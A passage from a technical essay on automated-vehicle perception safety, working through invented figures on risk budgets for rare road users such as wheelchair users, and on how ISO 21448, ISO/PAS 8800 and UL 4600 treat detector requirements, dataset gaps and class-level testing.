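Another part of the annex, C.6.3.2, splits the rate of hazardous behaviour into how often a trigger occurs and how likely the system is to fail when it does. Its example is a collision after a late or missed detection, which can happen only when an object is present. If a developer treats each class of road user as a separate trigger and adds up the results, as Putze and colleagues recommend for causes in general, the requirement becomes

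Σ (λ × m × h) ≤ A.

The sum runs over all classes. For each class, λ is the number of encounters per hour, m is the miss rate per encounter, and h is the chance that a miss causes harm. A is the tolerated harm rate for the vehicle, or its risk budget.

The figures in this example are invented. The taxi is allowed to cause harm at most once in 100 million hours (A = 10⁻⁸ per hour), and one miss in ten causes harm (h = 0.1). An encounter occurs when someone is in the taxi's path and the taxi has to react. The taxi encounters people on foot once in 100 hours (λ = 10⁻² per hour) and wheelchair users once in 100,000 hours (λ = 10⁻⁵ per hour).

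If the taxi misses every wheelchair user, pooled recall falls by only about 0.1 percentage points, because wheelchair users account for about one encounter in 1,000. But these misses cause 10⁻⁵ × 1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶ harms per hour, 100 times the budget. This is the main reason to do the calculation, since an average accuracy score would not reveal the problem.

The formula limits the total, and the developer decides how to divide it among the classes. The table compares the failing detector with two ways of staying within the budget.

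| Case (invented figures) | Miss rate, people on foot | Miss rate, wheelchair users | Harms per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every wheelchair user missed | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | about 10⁻⁶ |
| Half the budget for each class | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Same miss rate for both classes | about 10⁻⁵ | about 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁸ |

If each class gets half the budget, the taxi may miss one wheelchair user in 200 but only one person on foot in 200,000, which makes each encounter 1,000 times as dangerous for someone in a wheelchair. A developer could even allocate nearly the whole budget to wheelchair users, which would allow the taxi to miss almost 1% of them. So the budget rules out a detector that misses every wheelchair user, but it allows one that misses them far more often than everyone else.

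The limit gets looser as the class gets rarer. If the taxi meets a class only once in 10 million hours, missing every member of it would use up exactly the whole budget. For anything rarer, the formula on its own sets no limit. But the harm from such classes adds up. A hundred of them, each met once in 100 million hours and always missed, would cause ten times the tolerated harm. A developer who leaves them all out of the sum because each is negligible would badly underestimate the total.

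The other inputs need as much care as the miss rate. If the operator extends the service to a hospital and the taxi meets wheelchair users ten times as often, the miss rate for them must fall to a tenth of its earlier value to stay within their half of the budget. The chance of harm may also differ between classes, since someone on foot can sometimes jump aside. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) lists other perception failures besides misses, including wrong classification and wrong estimates of an object's state, such as its speed. The sum would need a separate term for failures like that of the road sweeper, which detected a squatting person and then drove round them as if they were a fixed obstacle.

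### Is a lower total enough?

Suppose the taxi starts with the same miss rate for both classes. A software update then cuts misses of people on foot by 10% but makes misses of wheelchair users 50 times as frequent. Total harm falls by about 5%, so the update is an improvement in net risk, and the taxi stays within its budget.

*Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) argues that this measure is too narrow. Koopman, UL 4600's lead technical contributor, and Widen, a legal scholar at the University of Miami, don't dispute that total harm should fall, but they object to treating a lower total as sufficient, partly because it can hide a transfer of risk from one group to another, as in the update above. They also argue that a fair comparison with human drivers is hard, because the baseline has to match the vehicle's roads and conditions.

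A fleet's overall injury rate may not reveal serious individual failures. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a robotaxi that followed a long articulated bus, tracked its front half, ignored its back half and drove into it. One such crash hardly changes a fleet's injury rate, but a human driver who did this would be negligent. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which orders vehicle recalls in the United States, also looks at specific defects and has not historically considered whether a vehicle reduces harm overall. One recall concerned a driving automation system that rolled through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. A robotaxi that regularly failed to detect wheelchair users could plausibly face a recall too, even if its fleet's overall injury rate were low.

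Koopman and Widen's evidence on unequal treatment is weaker. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 robotaxi incidents, 11 of them around the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district. But Koopman and Widen acknowledge that the district is also one of the busiest places in the country for emergency calls, which may explain much of the count.

In *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, Koopman (2025) applies the criticism to ISO 26262's definition of safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, which ISO 21448 also adopts. Koopman argues that in practice this definition means "not dangerous enough to be recalled", and that it differs from acceptable safety as "non-toxic" differs from "edible". The blog post *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* calls avoiding an increase in net harm "table stakes, not the final word". It also warns that a single software update can undo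 a positive balance, so a developer who sets class targets would have to recheck them after each release.

Allocating by risk still has serious arguments in its favor. A developer's time and data are limited. In the invented example with equal miss rates, halving the misses of people on foot prevents 1,000 times as much harm as halving the misses of wheelchair users, so requiring engineers to work on the rare class first could leave more people injured. Equal treatment also has no natural stopping point, because anyone can divide a class further, into wheelchair users at night, then at night in the rain, until no group is large enough to measure. To calculate a total risk, the developer must at least state how much harm each failure causes. UL 4600 lists adding up the risks of the whole vehicle as highly recommended (prompt element 6.1.1.3.a).

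A developer can combine the two positions by keeping the budget and adding a cap, for instance that the miss rate for any listed class may be at most ten times the rate for people on foot. In the example, even with full equality, at a miss rate of 10⁻⁵, wheelchair users take up only a thousandth of the risk budget. The difficulty is in building a detector that good and proving it, since a lower miss rate takes many more encounters to demonstrate. The factor of ten is as arbitrary as any other, and someone would have to defend it in the safety case. But a stated factor is open to challenge, whereas optimising only the total can leave wheelchair users with a high miss rate that nobody chose.

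### What the standards require of the detector

UL 4600 is the most specific of the three standards about what to measure. Hoss and colleagues describe the voting version, the draft that went to a vote before publication. Under 8.4.1, a developer who claims that perception performs acceptably must support this with at least the false negative and false positive rates, and may add "other relevant metrics", so a mean average precision score is not enough on its own.

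Requiring both the false-negative and false-positive rates makes sense because a developer can lower either one by moving the confidence threshold, which raises the other. Needless braking has its own acceptance criterion, so the threshold has to keep both missed objects and false detections within their limits.

However, the draft, as Hoss and colleagues report it, doesn't require these rates for each class. A developer could report a single pooled false negative rate, which in the example would be about 0.1% for a detector that misses every wheelchair user. UL 4600 also leaves the acceptable level to the safety case, where "acceptable" means sufficient to achieve the overall risk the developer has set for the vehicle. An assessor who wants class-level figures could make a stronger case by citing the requirement to justify an ontology that counts wheelchair users as pedestrians.

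ISO/PAS 8800 deals with the detector in Clause 9, on deriving safety requirements for the AI system. ISO's published preview lists subclauses on limiting how often output insufficiencies occur (9.5.4) and on metrics, measurements and threshold design (9.5.5). Clause 8.6 covers the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, so an assurance argument is evidently meant to include both. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, ISO/PAS 8800 recommends several sources for the requirements, including the safety requirements that the vehicle-level team has assigned to the component, the definition of the input space, and weaknesses found in operation.

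The same paper, by four Qualcomm engineers, gives the example of a car that offers hands-off driving on motorways and uses a perception module to recognise whether it is on one. The engineers use the property of fairness to derive a requirement that the module's accuracy may differ by at most 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas and between wet and dry roads. They offer all their figures as a proof of concept.

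This kind of limit could protect a rare class, and the example shows that a developer can derive one within ISO/PAS 8800. But 2% would be far too loose for the taxi, because missing 2% of wheelchair users would alone cause twice the harm that the invented budget allows. A limit on the difference in accuracy suits a component that is right 99% of the time. Where misses must be rarer than one in 100,000, the developer should limit the ratio of the miss rates instead.

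The Qualcomm example also shows that a target's meaning depends on what it counts. The module must be at least 99% accurate and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. It computes a confidence score at least five times a second, or 180,000 times in ten hours. If every score counts as a classification, 99% accuracy permits 1,800 errors in that time. The two limits are consistent only if the second one counts whole episodes.

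### Who supplies the breakdown?

After validation, the Qualcomm engineers compare the estimated risk with a target for the vehicle, such as one undesired event per million kilometres, and tighten the requirements if the risk is too high. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres, so the vehicle meets the target only if no more than one false classification in 1,000 leads to an undesired event. The example contains no estimate of that proportion, so it does not connect the limit on the module to the target for the vehicle.

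*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. According to the paper, ISO 21448 suggests breaking the vehicle's acceptance criterion down into performance that a team can verify for each component, but doesn't clearly explain how. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that this has already been done and that the AI component comes with target metrics and error rates, but the paper argues that this is not the case for Level 3 and above.

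They see less of a problem at lower levels of automation, where the driver provides a fallback. In their example, a lane-keeping system can be allowed to fail once in 1,000 hours because the driver will probably correct it, and field tests can demonstrate such a rate directly. Without the driver, the tolerable rate is far lower, and the perception system has to meet it.

One reply is that developers can revise their targets under ISO/PAS 8800. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of a model that estimates a battery's state of charge, describes how the vehicle's developers assign requirements to the AI system and then revise them as they learn what it can achieve. That would help the taxi's developer correct a bad target, but it doesn't provide a way to calculate the first one. The objections of Putze and colleagues to the annex formula suggest that Werling and colleagues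 are right about this gap.

Werling and colleagues propose to fill this gap by designing the vehicle so that its risk is easier to calculate. The developer identifies hazardous scenarios and gives the system redundant parts, then uses tests, field data and expert judgement to estimate how uncertain each part's performance is in each scenario. A simulation randomly samples combinations of these uncertainties to estimate the vehicle's overall risk, and a sensitivity analysis shows which matter most. The developer repeats this process to arrive at targets for the components.

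In an example from Werling and colleagues, a car has three sensors that detect pedestrians, and it brakes if at least two of them detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians respectively. Allowing for the limited data, Werling and colleagues estimate the miss rates at 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that two or more miss the same pedestrian is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Testing the whole system as a black box would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate, 100 times as many as testing the sensors individually.

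The saving depends on the sensors failing independently, which Werling and colleagues assume only for a first analysis and which is least likely to hold for rare classes. Suppose that wheelchair users again make up one encounter in 1,000 and that all three sensors miss every one of them, perhaps because a parked car hides anyone who sits that low. The combined system then misses at least one person in 1,000, roughly 90 times the estimate. The test may well not reveal this, because a sample of 1,000 encounters has about a 37% chance of containing no wheelchair user. To use the method for class targets, a developer would have to estimate how often the sensors fail together for each class separately.

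### Limiting sequences of misses

The allocation formula uses a miss rate per encounter, while detector tests usually produce rates per frame. No fixed factor converts one into the other, because missed frames are usually harmless unless they occur in a long unbroken run.

A developer can instead specify which sequences of errors are dangerous and limit how often they occur. To identify these sequences, the developer works backwards from the crash, starting with how long the car can go without braking before a collision becomes unavoidable. The developer then works out how long the tracker, the software that links detections from frame to frame and bridges short gaps, would have to lose the person to delay braking that long, and how many frames the detector would have to miss for that to happen.

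In this example, which also uses invented figures, a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). Its camera records ten frames a second, and the detector can find a person at 60 metres. After detecting the person, the car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, so it stops within about 26 metres. The detector can therefore miss the person in the first 22 frames without a collision. If it misses the first 25, the car hits the person at about 24 km/h, and if it misses the first 30, at about 42 km/h.

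The requirement could then be that the detector may miss the person for more than the first 22 frames in no more than a fraction m of encounters with this class. This m is the miss rate in the allocation formula, so the vehicle's budget now sets a limit that a tester can check by counting encounters. The developer can also set a stricter limit on longer sequences of missed frames, which lead to worse injuries. The tester needs recordings of whole approaches, because a set of unrelated images contains no sequences.

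The permitted number of missed frames also varies with the class. A pedestrian may be visible over the roof of a parked car from 60 metres away, while a wheelchair user behind the same car may come into view only at 35 metres. For the wheelchair user, the detector can miss only five frames before a collision becomes unavoidable. If it missed ten in a row, the wheelchair user would be injured and the pedestrian would not, even if the detection rate per frame were the same for both.

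## Specifying training and test data for rare classes

A limit on missed frames helps only if the training data contains enough wheelchair users for the detector to learn to meet it and the test set contains enough to check that it does. Suppose the taxi's developer has night-time images of thousands of people on foot but of only three wheelchair users. Clause 11 of ISO/PAS 8800 has the fullest procedure in the three standards for finding and closing such a gap. The developer must look for gaps and deal with those that threaten safety, but the clause does not specify how much data is enough.

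### What Clause 11 obliges

Hawkins (2025) lists the clause's binding requirements in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*. Hawkins works on safety cases at the University of York and sits on the British committee that mirrors the responsible ISO committee.

The developer must define a lifecycle for the datasets, from gathering the data to maintaining them. Within it, the developer has to analyse the datasets for insufficiencies, find their root causes and judge whether they could lead the AI system to violate a safety requirement. The dataset requirements must address the insufficiencies that could, and specify countermeasures to prevent or mitigate them. They must also trace to the AI safety requirements. For the taxi, the result might look like this:

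- AI safety requirement: at night, the detector misses a wheelchair user for more than five frames in at most one encounter in 200.
- Dataset insufficiency: the night images show only three wheelchair users.
- Root cause: the recording vehicles drove only on main roads after dark.
- Countermeasure: record at night near hospitals and stations.
- Dataset requirement: a stated number of different wheelchair users at night, spread over distances and types of street lighting.

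An assessor can ask for the specification of dataset requirements, the dataset lifecycle, and evidence from the lifecycle's phases and safety analyses. ISO's preview of ISO/PAS 8800:2024 lists a reference lifecycle, with subclauses on safety analysis, requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. Safety analysis takes up about six of the clause's roughly fifteen pages.

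### Looking for gaps before collecting data

The analysis can start before anyone records an image. Hawkins's list requires it but doesn't specify a method. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) applies Clause 11 to driving data and discusses four established methods. One is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which engineers apply guidewords such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to a plan. For the taxi, "no" could mean that the dataset has no wheelchair users at night, "less" that it has too few of them, and "wrong" that annotators label them as cyclists.

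Fault tree analysis works backwards from a hazard. If the taxi tries to drive round a wheelchair user as if they were a fixed obstacle, the engineers ask which data errors could have caused this. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they take each step of the process in turn and ask what could go wrong. In the fourth method, system-theoretic process analysis, they look for unsafe interactions between parts of a system, including the training process.

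*Introducing the ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert et al., 2025) provides a ready-made FMEA for eleven steps of machine learning. The first two steps are requesting and collecting data, and the possible failures include an incomplete request, recordings that don't match it, and data that arrive after the season has changed. Engineers rate each failure's severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection and multiply the three ratings to set priorities.

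The occurrence rating for a rare class such as wheelchair users should express how likely the dataset is to lack them, so it should be very high. An engineer could easily rate how often the taxi meets them instead. The product of the ratings would then be low, and the gap in the dataset would get a lower priority.

### Data that mirror the road, or balanced data?

Clause 11 also requires the developer to identify which properties of a dataset matter for safety. Abbaspour and colleagues name nine from ISO/PAS 8800: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. A representative dataset has much the same distribution as the conditions in which the system will operate. A complete one covers the whole input space, including safety-critical scenarios and plausible disturbances of the data. According to *PCICF* (2025),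 which presents a method for classifying pedestrian crossings, ISO/PAS 8800 also mentions diversity in size, age and pose. Of these attributes, pose is the most likely to make a team think of seated people.

The nine properties do not include balance, meaning similar numbers of examples for each class, but a developer may add others. Hawkins uses balance, together with relevance, accuracy and completeness. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency brake, predates ISO/PAS 8800. It uses the same four properties and credits them to Ashmore and colleagues (2021).

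A data set can't be both balanced and representative when a class is rare. If one person in 1,000 uses a wheelchair, as in the earlier invented example, a representative set of 10,000 people contains about ten wheelchair users, while a balanced set of the same size contains 5,000.

For training, ten is probably far too few. Hawkins notes that the samples of most interest for safety are often rare in naturally gathered data, and asks for enough of them to build a model that performs appropriately. But balancing the classes also changes the class frequencies the model learns. Suppose a wheelchair user is ten times as likely as a person on foot to appear as a certain blurred shape. Wheelchair users then account for 91% of such shapes in the balanced set, but only about 1% on the road, where people on foot outnumber them by 999 to one.

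This confusion does little harm if the taxi stops for both. But if the developer over-represents pedestrians relative to empty road, the same effect can cause needless braking. The developer can correct for it by rescaling the model's confidence values to match frequencies on the road, and then has to check the result on representative data.

For testing, suppose the detector misses 20% of wheelchair users and 1% of people on foot. The pooled miss rate is 1.02% on the representative set, which hides the problem. It is 10.5% on the balanced set, which is a poor estimate of how often the taxi will miss someone. The representative set also has too few wheelchair users to reveal the problem reliably, because the detector would find all ten of them about 11% of the time.

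The conflict is easier to resolve for testing than for training. The tester can add as many wheelchair users as possible to the test set, report the miss rate for them separately, and take the frequency of encounters from traffic surveys or fleet records. The allocation formula already treats these two figures as separate inputs. Hawkins also advises against balancing verification data the way development data are balanced, and instead adds extra images of extreme and difficult conditions.

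*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) warns that a dataset balanced by class may still be biased in other features, such as environmental conditions, gender or race. For example, if the developer recorded all 5,000 wheelchair users in a balanced dataset outside one hospital at midday, the dataset would be of little use for a service that runs at night.

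### Labels and the people they leave out

Label accuracy can conflict with completeness, because the hardest people to label are often the hardest to detect. One of Abbaspour and colleagues' sample requirements caps the occlusion of pedestrians in the dataset at 70%. This helps keep labels reliable, since annotators have to guess the outline of someone they can barely see. But it would also exclude a wheelchair user with only their head visible above a parked car, and the taxi needs to detect that person early. The developer could keep such images and mark their labels as uncertain.

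*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* similarly requires every data sample with pedestrians to show exactly one. This keeps the task simple, but if applied to the taxi, it would rule out any image of someone pushing a wheelchair user.

Annotators also need instructions that fit the class. AMLAS gives the example of recording a pedestrian's position at the point of the body closest to the roadway. For a wheelchair user, that could mean the knees or the footrest, which may stick out further. If annotators choose differently, they will record different positions for the same person, so the instruction should say whether to treat the chair as part of the body.

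Developers use models to label recordings because manual labelling is expensive, but Abbaspour and colleagues warn that these models make errors that reviewers cannot predict. A labelling model trained on data similar to the detector's may well miss the same wheelchair users. If it does so in the test set, the detector's misses are not counted, as with the unlisted road sign. Abbaspour and colleagues check labels with two general-purpose image models, which could help because their errors may differ.

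Data cleaning can also remove examples of rare classes. Schmitt and colleagues recommend automated checks for outliers, missing values and duplicates to remove misleading data. But a wheelchair user is also an outlier in a set of walking pedestrians, so someone should review the flagged data before deleting it.

### Splitting, verifying and validating the data

The developer divides the data into a training set, a development set for adjusting the model, and a test set. Abbaspour and colleagues describe splitting the data so that each label appears in the same proportion in the training and test sets. For a rare class, this can make the test results misleading. If all 200 images of wheelchair users come from one recording of one person, a random split puts that person in both sets. The detector may then recognise that person in testing but fail to detect other wheelchair users.

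ISO/PAS 8800 treats this problem as a matter of independence. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, splitting successive video frames between sets violates independence, as does taking all data from the same streets and in the same weather. They cite a study by Lilja and colleagues, which found that two public datasets used for online mapping, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, include the same places in their training and test sets. When the researchers separated the sets geographically, measured performance dropped significantly. For wheelchair users, the developer should separate the sets by person as well as by place, which leaves even fewer examples for each set.

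Verification then checks the dataset against its written requirements, and validation checks whether it suits its intended use. Abbaspour and colleagues illustrate verification with a requirement for at least 10,000 images, all annotated. A set of 11,000 images fails if only 9,500 are annotated. A set of 10,000 fully annotated images passes even if it contains no wheelchair users, because the requirement doesn't cover them. Only validation, or a requirement that covers wheelchair users, would reveal that they are missing.

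The coverage measure used in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) could help by checking whether the dataset contains combinations of conditions, such as rain at night. Suppose the taxi's developer describes each image by five properties with four values each, including posture and lighting. That gives 1,024 full combinations but only 160 pairs of values, so covering every pair is a more realistic goal.

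Sixteen well-chosen images can cover all 160 pairs, so even a tiny dataset can have full coverage. Coverage shows which combinations are absent, but not whether the others have enough examples. The measure also uses labels other than the class that the model predicts, so it will reveal a shortage of wheelchair users only if someone has labelled posture or mobility aids. Sahu and Carlan filter the suggested combinations by how likely they are in real life, since the suggestions might include sun, snow and a rainbow together. This filter needs care when rare combinations matter, because it could remove them.

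Abbaspour and colleagues rated the published documentation of three well-known public datasets, KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset, against the nine properties. For all three, they found only partial evidence of label accuracy, completeness and representativeness, because the documentation lacked items such as quantified label audits and explicit coverage targets. They found partial evidence of independence for KITTI and none for the other two. The ratings cover the documentation, not the images, and include no counts for rare classes. A developer who wants to use such a dataset in an assurance argument would first have to count the wheelchair users in it and audit their labels.

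Maintenance continues after release because roads and their users change. Abbaspour and colleagues suggest monitoring whether the model's inputs drift from the training data. But if the share of wheelchair users rises from 0.1% to 1% when the taxi starts serving a hospital, the overall distribution hardly changes. The developer would notice the increase sooner by counting each rare class separately.

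### Making up a shortfall

If the analysis shows too few wheelchair users in the data, the most direct remedy is to record more, but ordinary driving is a slow way to do so. By early 2026, Tesla had collected over 9 billion miles of supervised driving data, according to Abbaspour and colleagues. At an average of 30 miles per hour and the invented rate of one encounter per 100,000 hours, that distance would include only about 3,000 encounters with a wheelchair user in the vehicle's path. Sightings on the pavement would be far more frequent and could also help with training.

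Targeted collection speeds this up. Abbaspour and colleagues describe software that filters recordings by map location and by how well images match a written description, so a developer could search for wheelchairs near hospitals. The developer needs evidence that the search has not skewed the sample, because such software will find clearly visible wheelchairs more easily than dim or half-hidden ones. Staged recordings can fill some of the gaps. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) suggests using special test ranges or high-fidelity simulation to collect control data safely. A volunteer in a wheelchair could also cross in front of a car at night on a closed track. The developer would then need to show how closely the volunteers, chairs and lighting resemble those on the street.

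Augmentation makes altered copies of existing images, for example by changing the brightness or adding noise. A developer can make 3,000 images from photos of three wheelchair users this way, but those images still show only three people and three wheelchairs. The dataset requirement should therefore specify the number of people and encounters as well as the number of images. The developer should also train the model with and without the augmented data and compare the results on unaltered images of other wheelchair users. Augmentation is optional, since the final draft of ISO/PAS 8800 places it in the informative Annex G.

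Synthetic images, made with a simulator such as CARLA or a generative model, can show new people, chairs and streets. A simulator records each object's exact position, so nobody has to label its images by hand. Abbaspour and colleagues therefore rate simulators as strong on traceability and verifiability, but representativeness depends on how the user sets up the scenes. Adver-City, a synthetic dataset they cite, recreates dangerous road layouts from real accident reports, though its images may still look different from what a camera would record.

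The evidence needed depends on whether the images are for training or testing. If they are for training, the developer can train the model with and without them and compare the two versions on real wheelchair users. If the version trained with the images misses fewer wheelchair users and does no worse on other classes, it matters little whether the images look convincing.

Synthetic test images are harder to justify. A detector might find rendered wheelchairs, which have clean edges and even lighting, but miss real ones. The developer first has to show that the detector behaves similarly on both, for instance by rebuilding recorded scenes in the simulator and comparing where it fails. This comparison requires real recordings of the rare class, though fewer than a test using only real images would.

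In one published example, Hawkins fills a shortage of images in heavy rain with synthetic ones and has people inspect a random sample for relevance and accuracy. If reviewers inspect 100 images and find no fault, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of all the synthetic images are faulty. But if the generator never draws powered wheelchairs, for example, inspecting a sample won't reveal the omission. Abbaspour and colleagues propose adding simulated scenes with deceptive shadows to the test set as "objective evidence" that the system meets its safety requirements in extreme conditions. Their case study doesn't compare the simulated shadows with real ones, so that conclusion is too strong.

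The last option is to narrow the ODD. The taxi can't exclude wheelchair users, but it could run only in daylight until the developer has enough night recordings. ISO/PAS 8800 partly supports this. According to Hawkins, the AI team must identify cases where the system meets its requirements in only part of the input space and report them to the team responsible for the wider system. As with any exclusion from the ODD, the safety case must then cover the exceptions, such as a trip that runs past dusk.

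### What ISO 21448 and UL 4600 ask of the data

Annex D.2 of ISO 21448:2022 covers machine learning, and ISO says that ISO/PAS 8800 harmonises and extends the concepts there. Schmitt and colleagues report that developers should look for functional insufficiencies in the specification of machine learning and in its measurement data under ISO 21448, and that D.2.5 describes an analysis of the training process. *PCICF* repeats an example from the standard in which a detector ignores a skateboarder who moves faster than the pedestrians in its training data. A detector could ignore someone in a powered wheelchair for the same reason.

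According to Sahu and Carlan, ISO 21448 requires training and test data to approximate the real world well but gives no practical guidance on collecting them. Representative data alone would still leave the taxi with only ten wheelchair users in 10,000 people. If Sahu and Carlan's statement rests on Annex D.2, "requires" is also too strong, because the annex is informative. A developer can conform to ISO 21448 without following its annex on machine learning, whereas one who claims conformity with ISO/PAS 8800 has to analyse the datasets for gaps.

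UL 4600 covers machine learning in section 8.5. Schmitt and colleagues quote its requirement that training, verification and validation "shall use acceptable data" (8.5.3). They also report a requirement that learned functions be acceptably robust to variation in the data. Under 8.5.2.2, the developer must argue that verification and validation follow best practice for machine learning. These requirements are binding, but they again leave the developer to define "acceptable" in the safety case. An assessor could reject a dataset with only three wheelchair users as not "acceptable", although the quoted wording does not mention rare classes.

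UL's list of changes for the second edition does not include machine learning, so Section 8.5 has probably changed little since the first edition. Underwriters Laboratories' *UL 4600 Voting Version December 2019* (2019), which is free to read, is almost identical to the first edition.

Schmitt and colleagues object that all three standards call for rigour in machine learning without prescribing specific techniques. That fairly describes the data requirements, though Clause 11 of ISO/PAS 8800 goes further than the other two standards by requiring developers to link each safety-relevant gap to a countermeasure.

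### How many examples are enough?

No published account of the three standards reports a minimum number of examples per class, and UL's *Intent and key principles* states that UL 4600 contains no performance criteria.

The figures in the worked examples are the authors' own, and most are totals. Abbaspour and colleagues expect reviewers to confirm that their 10,000 images are statistically adequate for the ODD, but the case study includes no such calculation. They also use a minimum of 2,200 frames for a real-world test set. If each frame showed one randomly chosen person, a set of that size would contain about two wheelchair users on average, and 11% of such sets would contain none. Hawkins's road-sign dataset has about 52,000 images in 43 classes, an average of about 1,200 per class. Hawkins gives no count for each class, and meets the balance requirement partly by merging scarce wildlife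 signs into one class.

A developer can still work out how much training data a rare class needs. For example, it can train the model on 100, 200 and then 400 wheelchair users and measure how quickly the miss rate falls on a separate set. If the rate is still falling steeply at 400, more data will probably help. If it has levelled off above the target, the developer may need different data or a different model.

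The number of test encounters needed depends on the target miss rate. To show with 95% confidence that the detector misses no more than one wheelchair user in 200, the tester needs about 600 encounters without a miss. The encounters must be separate, because a camera recording ten frames a second produces 600 images of the same person in one minute.

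## Testing performance on known rare conditions

Ordinary driving would take far too long to produce 600 encounters. The taxi meets a wheelchair user in its path once in 100,000 hours, so it would need 60 million hours. A fleet of 1,000 taxis, each driving 16 hours a day, would take more than ten years, and the developer would have replaced the detector several times by then.

The test needs about 600 encounters to limit the chance that an inadequate detector passes by luck. If a detector misses one wheelchair user in 200, the limit set by the risk budget, its probability of no misses in n independent encounters is (1 − 0.005)ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about n = 600. Even a detector that misses only one wheelchair user in 1,000 has a 45% chance of failing the test by missing at least one in 600 encounters. The tester can decide in advance to allow one miss, but then needs about 950 encounters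 for the same confidence.

Testers therefore stage encounters on a closed track, select them from recordings or simulate them. At ten crossings an hour, 600 staged encounters take 60 hours instead of 60 million. But staged encounters are less independent. Suppose 20 volunteers each cross 30 times. If detection depends mainly on the person and the chair, the effective sample is closer to 20 than to 600. Detecting all 600 crossings would then show only that the detector fails for fewer than about 14% of such people.

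### What the standards require of the tests

In ISO 21448:2022, Clause 9 covers the verification and validation strategy, and Clause 10 covers the evaluation of known scenarios, while unknown scenarios have their own clause. ISO's preview lists separate parts of Clause 10 for sensing, planning, actuation and the integrated system, followed by an evaluation of the remaining risk from known hazardous scenarios (10.7). *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* adds that the standard's guidelines include tests of the software, the hardware and the whole vehicle.

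Hoss and colleagues note that under the provisional 2019 version of ISO 21448, the triggering events a developer has identified for perception can also serve as test scenarios. An annex lists aspects to consider when testing perception but doesn't specify how to carry out the tests. The 2021 draft has about ten pages on verifying and validating perception (C.4) and eight on choosing and sampling scenario parameters (C.5), all in an informative annex.

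No published account of Clauses 9 and 10 of ISO 21448 describes a rule that developers must break down results by class. But Clause 7.4 requires that no known scenario lead to unreasonable risk for specific road users, and a miss rate pooled across classes can't show that. A developer who has listed "wheelchair user crossing at night" as a scenario therefore needs a result for it, while one who has listed only "pedestrian crossing at night" could report a single figure for all pedestrians.

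A related standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, describes how to turn a scenario into a test case for automation at Level 3 and above. A test case needs an objective, inputs, steps, a test platform and an expected result. In the earlier example, the taxi approaches at 54 km/h at night and a wheelchair user comes into view from behind a parked car 35 metres ahead. The expected result could be that the detector finds the person within five frames and the taxi stops in time.

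Clause 12 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers testing. ISO's August 2024 draft separates tests of the AI component from tests of the AI system that contains it, and has further parts on test methods, virtual and physical testing, and safety-related performance. For the taxi, a component test would measure how often the detector misses wheelchair users in recorded images, while a system test would also include the tracker. The draft's next clause includes a safety analysis based on test results, so a failed test can help the developer find a cause that the first analysis overlooked.

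*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) reports that ISO/PAS 8800 recommends robustness testing, which checks whether performance holds up when the input changes. The developer chooses the metric, since the survey of metrics in Annex H is only informative. For a rare class, the most useful metrics are the miss rate at the confidence threshold the vehicle will use and the length of runs of consecutive misses.

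Under ISO/PAS 8800, the developer's safety requirements determine whether a pooled result is enough. If a requirement limits misses of wheelchair users, the test has to measure those misses, but a pooled rate could satisfy a requirement that covers only "pedestrians". However, Hawkins reports that the AI team also has to identify cases where the system meets its requirements in only part of the input space. A single average can't show where those parts are, so an assessor has a stronger basis for requesting separate results under ISO/PAS 8800 than under ISO 21448 or UL 4600.

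UL 4600 doesn't prescribe how to test perception, and a pooled pair of error rates could satisfy the 2019 voting version. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, the standard has a general requirement for robustness and explicitly identifies two challenges of neural networks: vulnerability to inputs designed to deceive them, and behaviour that can differ between runs.

A network is brittle if a change that would not matter to a person greatly changes its output. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) cites a picture of a monkey that a network took for a person after someone pasted a guitar over it. A detector may also find an object in one video frame and miss it in the next, although the scene has hardly changed. To test for this, the taxi's developer could hang a shopping bag on the wheelchair, add rain or dim the street lighting.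 The developer should report these results by class too, because a change that barely affects the detection of people on foot could make the detector miss most wheelchairs.

### SMIRK: requirements and test cases

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* describes such tests for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that exists only in a simulator. When the radar finds an object that the car would reach in less than four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly filter, rejects images unlike the training data, so that the car doesn't brake for a traffic cone. The ODD is a country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

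The requirements on pedestrian recognition include:

- a miss rate of at most 7% per image within 50 metres;
- at most one false positive per 1,000 images within 80 metres;
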